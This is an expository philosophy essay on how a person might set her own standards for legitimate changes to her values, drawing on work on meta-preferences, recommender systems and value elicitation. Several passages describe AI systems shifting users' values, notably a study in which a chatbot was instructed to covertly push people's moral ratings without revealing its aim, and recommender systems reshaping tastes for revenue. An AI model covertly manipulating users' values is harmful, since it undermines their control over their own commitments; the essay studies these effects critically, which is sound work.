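# Constraining reflection by a person's own standards for legitimate value change

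## What it means to hold reflection to one's own standards

People's values change over a lifetime, and reflection causes many of the changes. A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, or a settled judgement that something is worth caring about. Reflection is the thinking, learning and experience through which a person revises their values, so it includes reading a book or raising a child as well as arguing a point through. An influence is anything that can change a person's values, such as an argument, an experience, another person, a drug or a machine.

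Most people trust some influences on their values and distrust others. Someone may hope that travel will change what they care about, but be horrified at the thought of a cult doing it. Under a personal standard for legitimate value change, a person specifies in advance which influences may change their values, and a later change counts as legitimate only if it comes about in a way those rules allow. The idea interests philosophers because some of them define a person's real values as those the person would hold after ideal reflection. It matters to AI researchers because a system that serves a user's preferences can also shift them, and its designers need to know which shifts are acceptable.

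### The novel and the bliss machine

In simple cases, reflection needs no rules. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would be a poor way of helping him, because he would ask for box B if he knew. More knowledge would improve Fred's choice without changing his aim.

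The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which a person's aim itself would change. An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic, and she is not someone who avoids books. She must decide whether to treat what she would think after reading it as her considered view. The novel may be a kind of brainwashing, or it may reveal a more compelling way to live. She already knows that reading it would convince her of the latter, but knowing this does not help her decide.

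Carlsmith's other case is a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals there. Travel, good food and romantic love also work through reward, so the machine has the same kind of effect as they do. A woman who now values other things above pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. This change might be an addiction that she would endorse, or it might be the discovery of something she had been missing.

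One tempting test of legitimate value change is whether the process would have worked whatever its content. By that test, an orator who can talk an audience into anything is a suspect source of values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that came close to this. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated the immorality of everyday misdeeds on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to argue low ratings up and high ratings down. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of cases that participants had not discussed in moral terms did not change.

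The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move by chance when people rate again. The comparison cases are a weak check on this because they started near the middle, although the researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. If the result holds, the same tool moved people in either direction, which is what the test is meant to detect.

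The test still fails as a general rule. People grow attached to whichever town and family they were born into, and few would call those attachments illegitimate. And the novel passes the test, because its content is what converts readers. A deeper problem arises for anyone who thinks there are no truths about value apart from people's attitudes. They cannot make the usual complaint against an orator who could persuade anyone of anything, which is that his success is no sign of truth.

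### Different paths, different values

The natural reply to the altruist is that her real values are whatever she would hold after enough reflection. Philosophers have developed this reply by describing an idealisation procedure, a specified course of learning and reflection whose outcome is supposed to show what a person really values. It typically involves full information, vivid imagination, calm and plenty of time.

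The reply works only if the different courses of reflection lead to the same values. If *v* is a person's present values, and *a* and *b* are influences that each turn one set of values into another, reflection is path dependent when *b*(*a*(*v*)) differs from *a*(*b*(*v*)). The outcome then depends on the order of the influences (or, more broadly, on their selection). For example, *a* could be the novel and *b* a year of work in a refugee clinic. If the altruist reads the novel first, she may spend the year resenting her patients. If she works in the clinic first, the novel may strike her as shallow. She has the same two experiences either way, so requiring her to take in *all* the relevant information gives no basis for choosing between the outcomes.

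The best controlled evidence on how much this happens in practice concerns small shifts in moral judgement. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. In one pair, taken from the trolley problem, a bystander saves five people from a runaway vehicle either by pushing a man into its path or by switching it onto a side track where it kills one person. People who saw the pushing case first were more likely to judge the two cases alike, and the order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else.

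Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect of order. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before each answer, with instructions to weigh arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of the case. The wait and instructions did not reduce the effect. It was also no smaller among participants who claimed expertise on these puzzles or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand.

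These experiments tested ratings of trolley cases after fifteen seconds of thought, whereas an idealisation procedure would involve years of thought about commitments like altruism. They therefore do not show that whole lives of reflection would diverge, but they do mean we cannot assume that training and a moment's care are enough to make order irrelevant.

There is also evidence on the other side. Many philosophers picture good moral thinking as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. Freivogel (2023) simulated this process with a formal model. The simulations did not produce a unique result, but they did increase agreement between differing views, and Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium supports several positions but not all. The same seems likely to be true of people. Hardly any course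 of reflection would lead the altruist to devote her life to eating bricks. But some thoughtful people do arrive at egoism, and convergence on most other questions would not help her with this one.

### Where a rule could come from

If the altruist wants to decide before reading the novel whether it would change her values legitimately, she needs a standard, which could come from three sources. It could come from outside her and apply equally to everyone. It could also come from her actual attitudes about how her values should change, or from the attitudes she would have if she were wiser and better informed.

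Nora Ammann, a researcher who works on value change and AI, offers a rule that comes from outside the person's own standards. Her cases involve three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel is bored by it but has an inkling that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a video platform's recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees, keeps showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with it.

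Because all three people come to love jazz, Ammann distinguishes them by how the change happened, not by whether loving jazz is good. For Ammann, a change is legitimate to the degree that the person determines it themselves and stays able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have walked out of any concert, but the cult's methods took away Elsa's ability to change course. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced the videos on them, but they sought nothing out, the company's revenue shaped what they saw, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann presents the test as a starting point and wants to try it on harder cases, such as parenting and education.

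Many people who work on AI see a need for such a test. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who learn more about what they already want from people whose values change. It cites Ammann for the point that avoiding unwanted shifts in values would require telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

But the novel is a hard case for Ammann's test. Nobody makes the altruist read it, and she can stop on any page. By Ammann's criteria, reading it looks rather like Daniel's concerts, except that Daniel hoped to be changed and the altruist dreads it. Halfway through, she could still put the novel down but may no longer see a reason to. A defender of the test could say that an influence weakens self-determination if it removes the wish to stop. That may be right, but then jazz weakened Daniel's self-determination too, because falling in love with it removed his wish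 to stop.

Deferring instead to a wiser version of herself would bring back her original question of what it means to reflect well, because a wiser self is one that has reflected well. The idea still has some appeal, since her present views about good reflection may be mistaken. But if the wiser self has read the novel, she will be hearing from an egoist who recommends it, and a process that changes someone's values can easily produce values that approve of the process.

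Holding reflection to a person's own standards means judging it by her current attitudes about how her values should change. Even the usual conditions for ideal reflection depend on attitudes of this kind. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that full information, freedom from pressure and time to ponder are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. Someone has to prefer calm reflection to reflection in the heat of the moment. A personal standard makes that choice explicit and gives it to the person whose values are at stake. This invites objections, since people's attitudes to reflection can conflict or be mistaken.

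### The personal standard

Stating the proposal precisely requires distinguishing three kinds of attitude. A first-order value is about the world, such as the altruist's care for strangers. A second-order attitude, or meta-preference, is about one's own values, such as wishing one did not enjoy cruelty. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) gives the example of someone who dislikes exercise and also dislikes that about themselves. A preference-change preference is about the process by which one's preferences change, whatever the result. The altruist might be content to become an egoist through years of experience but still object to becoming one by reading a novel over a weekend.

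A person's standard consists mainly of her preference-change preferences, held firmly enough to serve as rules. In the notation above, an influence *a* would turn her values *v* into *a*(*v*). If the change meets her standard, *a*(*v*) becomes her new set of values; otherwise she keeps *v*. In practice, rejecting a change might mean leaving a book unread, or reading it and declining to act on the conversion that follows.

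Yudkowsky's essay contains an early version of the idea. It proposes humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the goal for a machine far more intelligent than people. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. The definition ends by requiring that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Yudkowsky explains that the procedure should first establish which desires a person would want it to count, and then use only those to work out what the person wants done.

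Yudkowsky uses Fred again to illustrate the difference this makes. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky excludes the decision to kill from Fred's volition because of Fred's own attitude towards hatred, so he doesn't need an outside rule against murder.

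The self-referring clause differs from a personal standard in two ways. It selects among desires, whereas a personal standard selects among the influences that produce them. It also shifts between what Fred wants counted now and what he *would* want counted, so it draws on both his actual and his idealised attitudes. Yudkowsky allows that different initial definitions of volition could settle into different final ones, each best by its own standard, and says he could accept that if the resulting world is a good one to live in. He also calls the essay already obsolete, so it is better read as the origin of the idea than as a finished design.

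*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes one possible rule, a meta-preference for "bounded influence", which limits how much an AI system may shift a person's preferences at each step and in total over a period. If a probability distribution over the person's choices represents their preferences, standard measures of the distance between distributions can quantify these shifts. Such a rule would probably exclude the novel. It would also exclude a conversation with a friend that changed the altruist's mind just as much for reasons she respects, unless she also adds rules about the reasons for a change.

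She could protect her altruism from the novel by refusing every influence, but that would also shut out every argument she would have been glad to hear. Lock-in is a state in which values can no longer change, even for reasons the person would have accepted. A standard is supposed to prevent bad changes without causing lock-in.

### Manipulation and the limits of noticing

The altruist needs more than a rule that no manipulation may change her values, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Bypassing reason seems to fit hypnosis, but a graphic film about the dangers of smoking also works on the feelings, and few people would call it manipulative. Trickery fits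 what Iago does when he feeds Othello false suspicions, but it doesn't fit nagging.

The most important dispute for a personal standard is whether manipulation must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum say that the target must not be consciously aware of the influence or easily able to become aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples, since they are easy to notice and most people still call them manipulation. Some defenders of hiddenness reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be secret, but a teenager nagging for a new phone has no secret intention.

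The counterexamples seem to rule out defining manipulation as hidden influence. Manipulation here means influence that works by trickery, by pressure short of coercion, or by bypassing a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices. Hiddenness still matters in practice because the altruist can apply a rule against nagging herself, since she will know when someone nags her, but she needs help to apply a rule against covert influence. Participants in the chatbot study rated the persuading chatbot and the neutral one as equally likeable and equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take to show that people did not notice the persuasion. This evidence is indirect, since a person can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

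A ban on manipulation would not be enough either, even if manipulation were perfectly defined. The novelist may have written sincerely, without trying to manipulate anyone, in which case the ban would not apply. The altruist objects to what the book would do to her, and a standard of her own can rule that out.

### Stability and resistance to manipulation

Suppose the altruist writes down the rule that no book may change how much she cares about strangers if it converts most of its readers to a single outlook. Whether the rule protects her depends first on whether it lasts. A standard is itself a set of attitudes, and attitudes change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* claims that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant on the corner can change what someone wants for lunch without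 changing their wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change even that. The claim is plausible for preferences about lunch, but the paper supports it with philosophical argument and examples, and doesn't measure how long a rule like the altruist's would survive. She could also lose the rule by drift, through a series of changes that are each acceptable when made but lead to a position she would have rejected at the start.

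Someone trying to manipulate her values might be able to change the rule first. If a second novel can persuade her that rules about novels are cowardly, the standard is as easy to manipulate as the altruism it protects, and the manipulator needs only one more step. There is some evidence against assuming that general rules are harder to change than particular judgements. In the 2012 experiment, the order of the puzzles also affected which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed. Those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to reject the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find this order effect among philosophers for a principle about harmful acts and omissions. The experiment tested principles about trolley cases, not rules about how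 one's own values may change, and nobody in it was trying to change the philosophers' principles.

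## What a personal standard contains and how it is elicited

The altruist's rule about books that convert most of their readers would block the novel's influence, but it doesn't cover cults, drugs or persuasive friends, so her standard needs more clauses. A clause can govern the source of an influence, the channel it works through, its content, its speed and reversibility, or the direction it moves her values.

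### What a clause can govern

A source clause limits influences according to who is behind them and what they want. The altruist might let an old friend change her mind about charity but refuse the same change from a company that earns money by it. Matija Franklin, Hal Ashton, Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe a guideline of this kind from behavioural science. It favours nudges, which make it easier for people to do what is good for them, over "sludge", which serves whoever designed it. A source clause can exclude a good argument because it comes from a salesman. She may still want such a clause, because she cannot check every argument and a salesman has a reason to show her only those that help him sell.

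A channel clause distinguishes argument, experience and drugs. Franklin and his co-authors give a reason for refusing subliminal influence, taken from the philosopher Colburn, that people unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. That reason doesn't extend to a drug taken knowingly. If someone takes a pill that makes him love jazz, and knows what the pill does, he understands why he loves it. A clause against the pill needs another reason, such as that it changed his taste without his hearing any jazz.

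A content clause concerns the subject matter, as when the altruist refuses to read books that defend egoism. Speed and reversibility often go together, but not always. An enthusiasm picked up on holiday arrives in a day and fades in a month, whereas a person may grow into a religious order over ten years and find it almost impossible to leave.

All of these clauses are mainly about the means of change, while a direction clause is about the result. People can care about one without the other. Someone who wants to become more patient may accept almost any means, including medication. Someone else may have no view about what their politics should become but insist that any change come through argument.

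A content clause can hide a preference about which way a person's values change. If the altruist refuses one-sided books in favour of egoism but reads one-sided books in favour of altruism, she is protecting her altruism. A person can check for this by asking whether she would apply the clause to a similar influence that pushed her the other way.

### Preferences about preferences

Direction clauses can be coherent, even though it seems that a person who wholeheartedly wanted to care more about animals would do so already. Ashton and Franklin give a counterexample in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. His taste conflicts with his attitude towards that taste, but he isn't confused.

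Crossing the two attitudes gives four combinations, which Ashton and Franklin name as follows.

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having this preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having this preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, and someone who regrets disliking exercise has a guilty hatred. An altruist who is glad that she cares about strangers has a righteous pleasure, although "pleasure" is a poor word for altruism.

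The table records how someone regards their present preferences. Ashton and Franklin use the term "conative preferences" for wishes about one's future preferences, such as the wish to like mushrooms. They admit that the difference is slight, but a man may be embarrassed by his love of bad television and still hope to enjoy it for the rest of his life. A recommender system that made him stop enjoying it would go against his conative preference, even if it had correctly detected his embarrassment. Ashton and Franklin add that a system can wrong people by blocking a change they want. A platform that never showed mushroom recipes to someone who wanted to like mushrooms would leave them stuck with their dislike.

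The two papers differ in their terms. *Recognising the importance of preference change* counts wishes about future preferences as meta-preferences and uses "conative" for any mental state that aims to bring something about. Both papers use "preference-change preference" only for attitudes to the process of preference change. A direction clause therefore expresses a conative preference, and clauses about source, channel or speed express preference-change preferences.

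### Why causes are not enough

Ashton and Franklin use these distinctions to criticise technical remedies for recommender systems that shift their users' tastes. Tom Everitt and colleagues would have the system choose items to suit the preferences the user would have had without ever using it, so that changing the user's actual preferences would bring the system no benefit. Micah Carroll and colleagues would penalise a system for shifts that differ from those a random selection of items would cause. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues would stop the algorithm from using changes in the user's preferences as a means to its objective. Each remedy classifies a change by how the system causes it.

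The objection is that some users want their tastes to change. Suppose a video platform shows two men the same cooking clips until both like mushrooms. One had always wanted to like them. The other was content to dislike them, because his wife is allergic and he never missed them. The causes are the same in both cases, so describing them can't show that the change was welcome to one man and unwelcome to the other. Showing that requires knowing what each man wanted his tastes to be.

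This argument shows that causal analysis is insufficient, but a standard still depends on it. Most of the clauses the altruist might include in her standard are about causes. For example, she can't apply a rule against paid persuasion without knowing who paid for what. Removing a platform's incentive to reshape its users is also worthwhile, even if some users would enjoy being reshaped.

### Which preference gives way

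Franklin and his co-authors note that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should not override a strong first-order preference. A mild wish to care less about music, for example, would not show that a devoted cellist should give up music. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) offers a formal method for settling such conflicts, following a suggestion by the economist Amartya Sen. A person ranks the comparisons that make up her preferences, and the ranking determines which comparisons she keeps when a new preference conflicts with them.

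Suppose the altruist has a bonus to spend. She would rather give it to strangers (S) than to her family (F), and would rather give it to her family than spend it on her own comforts (C). From S > F and F > C, she infers S > C. After an exhausting year, she finds that she now puts her comforts ahead of strangers, so C > S. If she simply adds this to her other preferences, they form a circle, S > F > C > S, in which every option is worse than some other. To avoid this, she has to give up S > F or F > C. She doesn't consider S > C separately, because she had only inferred it from those two.

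Haret and Wallner's procedure starts with the new preference and adds every old comparison that is not part of a circle. It then goes through the remaining comparisons from the most important to the least, adding each one unless it would complete a circle. Comparisons of equal importance go in together or not at all. The result depends on what she ranked higher:

- If S > F matters more to her than F > C, she keeps it and ends with C > S > F.
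- If F > C matters more, she ends with F > C > S.
- If they matter equally, she loses both and keeps only C > S, with no view on where her family belongs.

The same tiring year could therefore put her family last or first. If she had also ranked lottery tickets below her own comforts, they would stay at the bottom in every case, because they are not part of the circle.

Haret and Wallner stipulate that the new preference comes from an authoritative source, so their model always accepts it. Their ranking therefore governs only what happens after a person accepts an influence, but a personal standard also has to determine whether she should accept it. Ties cause a further problem, because the procedure has to start from a complete ranking of the options. A tie can leave her with an incomplete ranking, which she may be unable to use for the next revision.

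Haret and Wallner also prove that any revision method that meets their conditions for rational change behaves as if such a ranking guided it. An observer could therefore work out the altruist's ranking from the comparisons she gives up in a series of imagined conflicts. That would be useful because most people could not write down their own ranking.

### Ways of finding out a person's standard

The obvious way to elicit a person's standard is to ask her. She can then state rules about the source, channel and speed of value change, including rules she may never have had occasion to act on. But people do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can affect the answer. Someone who has never thought about which influences should be allowed to change her values may also be making up her answer as she gives it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Franklin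 and Ashton wrote later with Tan Zhi-Xuan and Micah Carroll, takes the view that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If so, an interviewer should record both each rule and the reason for it, since the reason may help with cases the rule does not cover.

Observing what people do cannot replace asking them. Someone who watches recommended videos until three in the morning may love them or may be failing to stop. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed formally that observed behaviour cannot reveal both a person's preferences and how rationally the person pursues them, unless the observer adds assumptions about what counts as rational. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that it cannot even rule out the hypothesis that people systematically try to get what they do not want.

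Asking for a person's consent before exposure avoids the need for a complete standard. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system that understood how an item would change a user's preferences could ask the user's permission before showing it. They cite film classification as an existing model, since it warns viewers about violence or sex before they buy a ticket. But film classifiers only describe what a film contains, and consent to preference change would need a forecast of the effect on a particular person, which is much harder to produce. The altruist has such a forecast for the novel, but nobody could give her one for most books. A video platform also shows a user thousands of items, each with a tiny effect, so asking permission would make more sense for a month of viewing than for a single clip.

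Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing users what the system has inferred about them. If a user sees that the system has inferred she loves 1970s musicals, she can say that the inference is wrong, and the system can then treat her recent viewing as an anomaly. Her response reveals which preferences she accepts as her own, but less about how she would want them to change. A system that learned her standard could also try to change it.

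People may find it easier to judge cases than to state rules. An interviewer could ask the altruist about changes she has already undergone, such as losing her faith at university or becoming less patient after a promotion, and infer the clauses of her standard from her verdicts. But she judges each past change with values that the change helped to produce. Asking about imagined changes avoids this problem, because she has not yet undergone them.

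### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ran the largest trial of this approach in the literature on AI and values, reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* To find out which values a chatbot should follow, they recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a ten-year-old who refuses to do homework, or a user asking what weapons the rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

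GPT-4, an AI model made by OpenAI, then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. When participants gave slogans, it drew out more personal answers by asking about choices they had made. It summarised the result on a "values card", and 97 per cent of participants reached this stage.

Each participant next read three short stories, also written by GPT-4, about a person who moved from one participant's value to another's, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person had become wiser. The researchers counted a move as a gain in wisdom if the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one, or balanced it with other things that matter, so that the person no longer needed the old value in that situation. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and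 100 arrows. The median participant took 15 minutes.

On the homework question, for example, participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values serve a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity serves it better. They did not rank igniting curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment. The researchers call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the parent has started to care about something else.

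A personal standard could plausibly include a direction clause that allows values to change through gains in wisdom but not through shifts in focus. For the altruist, this would seem to exclude egoism, since egoists care about something else. But a convert might say that the novel helped her see that she had always wanted altruism to make her feel that her life mattered. Whether the change counts as a gain in wisdom or a shift in focus then depends on how she describes it, and she can take her description from the novel.

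The study has the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each move would look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. A useful test would be to tell each story in the opposite direction too and see whether participants reject it. The graph contained only one small cycle, in which a chain of supposed gains led back to its starting point. This is limited evidence of agreement about direction, because a graph with barely more arrows than values has few places for a cycle to form, and GPT-4 proposed all the moves.

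The best-known result is also less clear than it seems, because the researchers describe it in two ways. They showed participants their own value between two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. An appendix gives the same figure as the proportion who endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a much stronger claim. Only the first description matches the question the researchers say they asked.

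One published interview shows how an interviewer can leave out a condition. A woman opposed to abortion said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, and that she had since "matured" in her faith. She was judging a change in her own values. The resulting card said that the chatbot should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted this for fellow Christians but not for followers of other religions, and the interview ended without a change to the card. A personal standard consists largely of such conditions, so an interviewer who omits them may record a different standard from the one the person holds.

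Participants also judged changes in other people, and every story gave a thoughtful reason for the change. Nobody had to say whether a gain in wisdom would still count if a drug or a cult had caused it. The method therefore elicits preferences about the direction of change but leaves out most preferences about how the change happens.

Later work has not filled that gap. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which the moral graph's creators wrote with a larger group, calls for models of value that can distinguish a reconsideration someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. It describes this family of approaches as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. It also warns that long conversations with a chatbot make it hard to tell what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted.

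*AI and My Values* (2026) used AI to build portraits of participants' values from their earlier conversations. Participants then compared pairs of value charts three times, without knowing how each chart had been made. This format may help elicit a personal standard because a blind comparison gives people something to reject, whereas a person shown a single flattering portrait may just agree with it. The charts describe first-order values, but an interviewer could present two draft standards in the same way.

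Even a careful interview may change the standards it is meant to measure. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend an action or advocate any value. The others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Immediately afterwards, the chatbot users gave values such as personal success more priority than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next task. If standards respond in the same way, an interviewer should ask for them at least twice, some days apart, and at least once without a chatbot.

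### Five clauses and four influences

Suppose the altruist sits down and writes one clause of each kind:

1. **Source.** Nobody may change my values for their own profit, or while hiding that they are trying to.
2. **Channel.** Argument and experience may change my values. Drugs and other direct interventions in my brain may not.
3. **Content.** No book, film or programme may change how much I care about strangers if it converts most of its audience to a single outlook.
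4. **Pace.** A change counts only once it has lasted a year, and only if I could still undo it.
5. **Direction.** I may come to care about strangers more, but not less.

A change must satisfy every clause that applies to it. The table gives the verdicts on the novel, the persuading chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment, an antidepressant and the birth of a child.

| | Source | Channel | Content | Pace | Direction |
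|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Unclear | Refused |
| Chatbot | Refused | Allowed | Silent | Unknown | Unclear |
| Antidepressant | Allowed | Refused | Silent | Allowed after a year | Allowed |
| Child | Silent | Allowed | Silent | Refused | Unclear |

The standard rules out the novel, as she intended. It is unclear whether the novel fails the pace clause, because after a year as an egoist nothing would prevent her from going back to altruism, but she would no longer want to. The direction clause is the main reason the novel is ruled out, but it is too broad. It would also rule out egoism reached after twenty years of arguments she respected, which amounts to lock-in for this one value. Without the direction clause, the content clause would still rule out the novel, but it would allow an essay that persuades one reader in fifty, even if she was that reader.

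She can test the content clause by imagining a second novel that turns most of its readers into altruists. The direction clause allows this change, but the content clause forbids it. If she wants to make an exception, she objected to the first novel mostly because of where it led its readers.

Teng and colleagues instructed the chatbot to act as an empathetic, neutral ethics coach and to influence the participant's rating subtly, without revealing the direction. It was to raise matters such as foreseeable harm through questions and comparisons, without judging the participant. The channel clause allows these methods. The source clause rules out the influence because its aim was hidden, but she could apply that clause only if someone told her about the instructions, and people are often wrong about what has influenced them.

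Other clauses give no clear answer. The content clause was written for books, films and programmes, and this chatbot pushed different people in opposite directions. The researchers followed participants for two weeks, so nobody knows whether the change would last a year. It is also unclear whether judging a misdeed half a point less harshly means caring less about strangers, and she never said how small a change her standard should ignore.

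Suppose she has been depressed for months and has stopped caring about most things, including strangers. Her doctor prescribes a drug that would probably restore her concern for them. Her direction clause allows this, but her channel clause forbids it. She could borrow Haret and Wallner's idea and rank the direction clause above the channel clause. That would let her take the drug, but it would also commit her to accepting a pill that made healthy people more generous, which she may well want to refuse.

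An exception for treating illness would fit her wishes better, but it needs a baseline, which the standard lacks. The drug changes her values compared with this month but restores them compared with last year. The depression had already changed them through a channel she never approved, and withholding approval does not reverse that change.

She may come to love her child within a day, and she will probably never be able to undo it, so the change violates the pace clause. Whether it violates the direction clause is unclear. She may care about strangers as much as before and still give them less, because someone else now comes first. "Less" could refer to the strength of her concern or to its place in her ranking, and until now she had no reason to say which. Most parents would rather amend the pace clause than treat love for their children as illegitimate, but her standard has no rule for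 amendments.

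## Which self judges each change

If the altruist has a child and then amends her pace clause to allow for it, she is changing a rule she wrote before she became a mother. Her earlier self might have refused the amendment. The clauses alone cannot settle this disagreement, because her earlier and later selves would apply different versions of the standard.

### Four rules for applying a standard

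The safeguard is a procedure that a person repeats for each influence on her values:

1. She starts with her current values, *v*, and her standard.
2. She considers an influence *a*, such as a novel, a job or a drug.
3. She predicts the result, which is a new set of values, *a*(*v*), and perhaps a new standard too.
4. She checks the change, and the way it would come about, against the standard, then admits or refuses the influence.

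The altruist has only one standard when she begins. But suppose she admits a year of work in a refugee clinic, which leaves her so impatient with theory that she drops the clause allowing arguments to change her values. When a friend next offers her an argument, she could check it against the standard she wrote before the clinic or the one she holds now. There are at least four rules she could follow:

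- The earlier self decides: every change must pass the standard she wrote at the start.
- The current self decides: each change must pass the standard she holds just before it.
- The later self decides: each change must pass the standard she holds after it.
- All selves must agree: each change must pass every one of these standards.

A "self" here means a person at a particular time, with the values and standard she has then. Whether any version of her standard deserves authority over her is a separate question.

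A person's standards are attitudes about her values, and because these attitudes can also change, the question of which self to consult comes up again one level higher. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit similarly proposed making big decisions according to one's preferences about which preferences to have. But as Strohmaier and Messerli point out in *Preference Change*, those preferences can change too. A woman who wants to remain someone who prefers travel to family life may stop wanting that once she is a mother.

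The prediction in step 3 is often impossible. The altruist could instead let an influence act on her and check the result afterwards, but by then she would already have the new values.

### The earlier self decides

This rule applies the standard the altruist wrote at the start to every influence she meets, whatever order she meets them in. Someone who talks her into a laxer standard gains nothing, because the original one still applies.

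Judging each change by a person's starting values locks those values in, which is worst when they are bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, values at the outset and then serves those values permanently. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

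Another of their examples is harder to judge. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. Under the earlier-self rule, the assistant should refuse, as she first asked. Some legal devices let people bind their later selves in much the same way. But the rule would have the assistant refuse even if Alice had recovered or decided that a shorter life with burgers suits her better.

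It also needs a starting date, and nothing in the altruist's life determines what that date should be. If she had written her standard at sixteen, it might have protected a religious faith that she lost at university. Because she writes it at thirty-five, it protects the values she holds after losing that faith. She can defend the later date by saying that she knew more at thirty-five, but by the same reasoning she should wait until fifty.

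### Growth that nobody can judge beforehand

Another objection to letting the earlier self decide is that she may be unable to understand what she is refusing. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that a person trying to acquire a new value acts on reasons whose force she cannot yet fully grasp. This seems to fit Daniel, who had only an inkling to go on. Beforehand, he could not have explained what was good about jazz in a way that would persuade someone who found it boring. If the earlier self accepts only changes whose reasons she already finds compelling, she will reject Daniel's new taste for jazz and also much of education.

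The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot assess some experiences in advance. In Strohmaier and Messerli's account of her view, an experience is transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, in a way that nothing else could, and also changes their core preferences. Her best-known example is having a first child. Under standard decision theory, a woman deciding whether to have one would put a value on each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Paul objects that the woman cannot put a value on being a mother, because she would have to imagine what it would be like for her, and only having a child can teach her that. Paul thinks statistics about other parents are too coarse to help. Even if the woman could imagine motherhood, she would still have to choose whether to judge it by her present preferences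 or by the ones it would give her.

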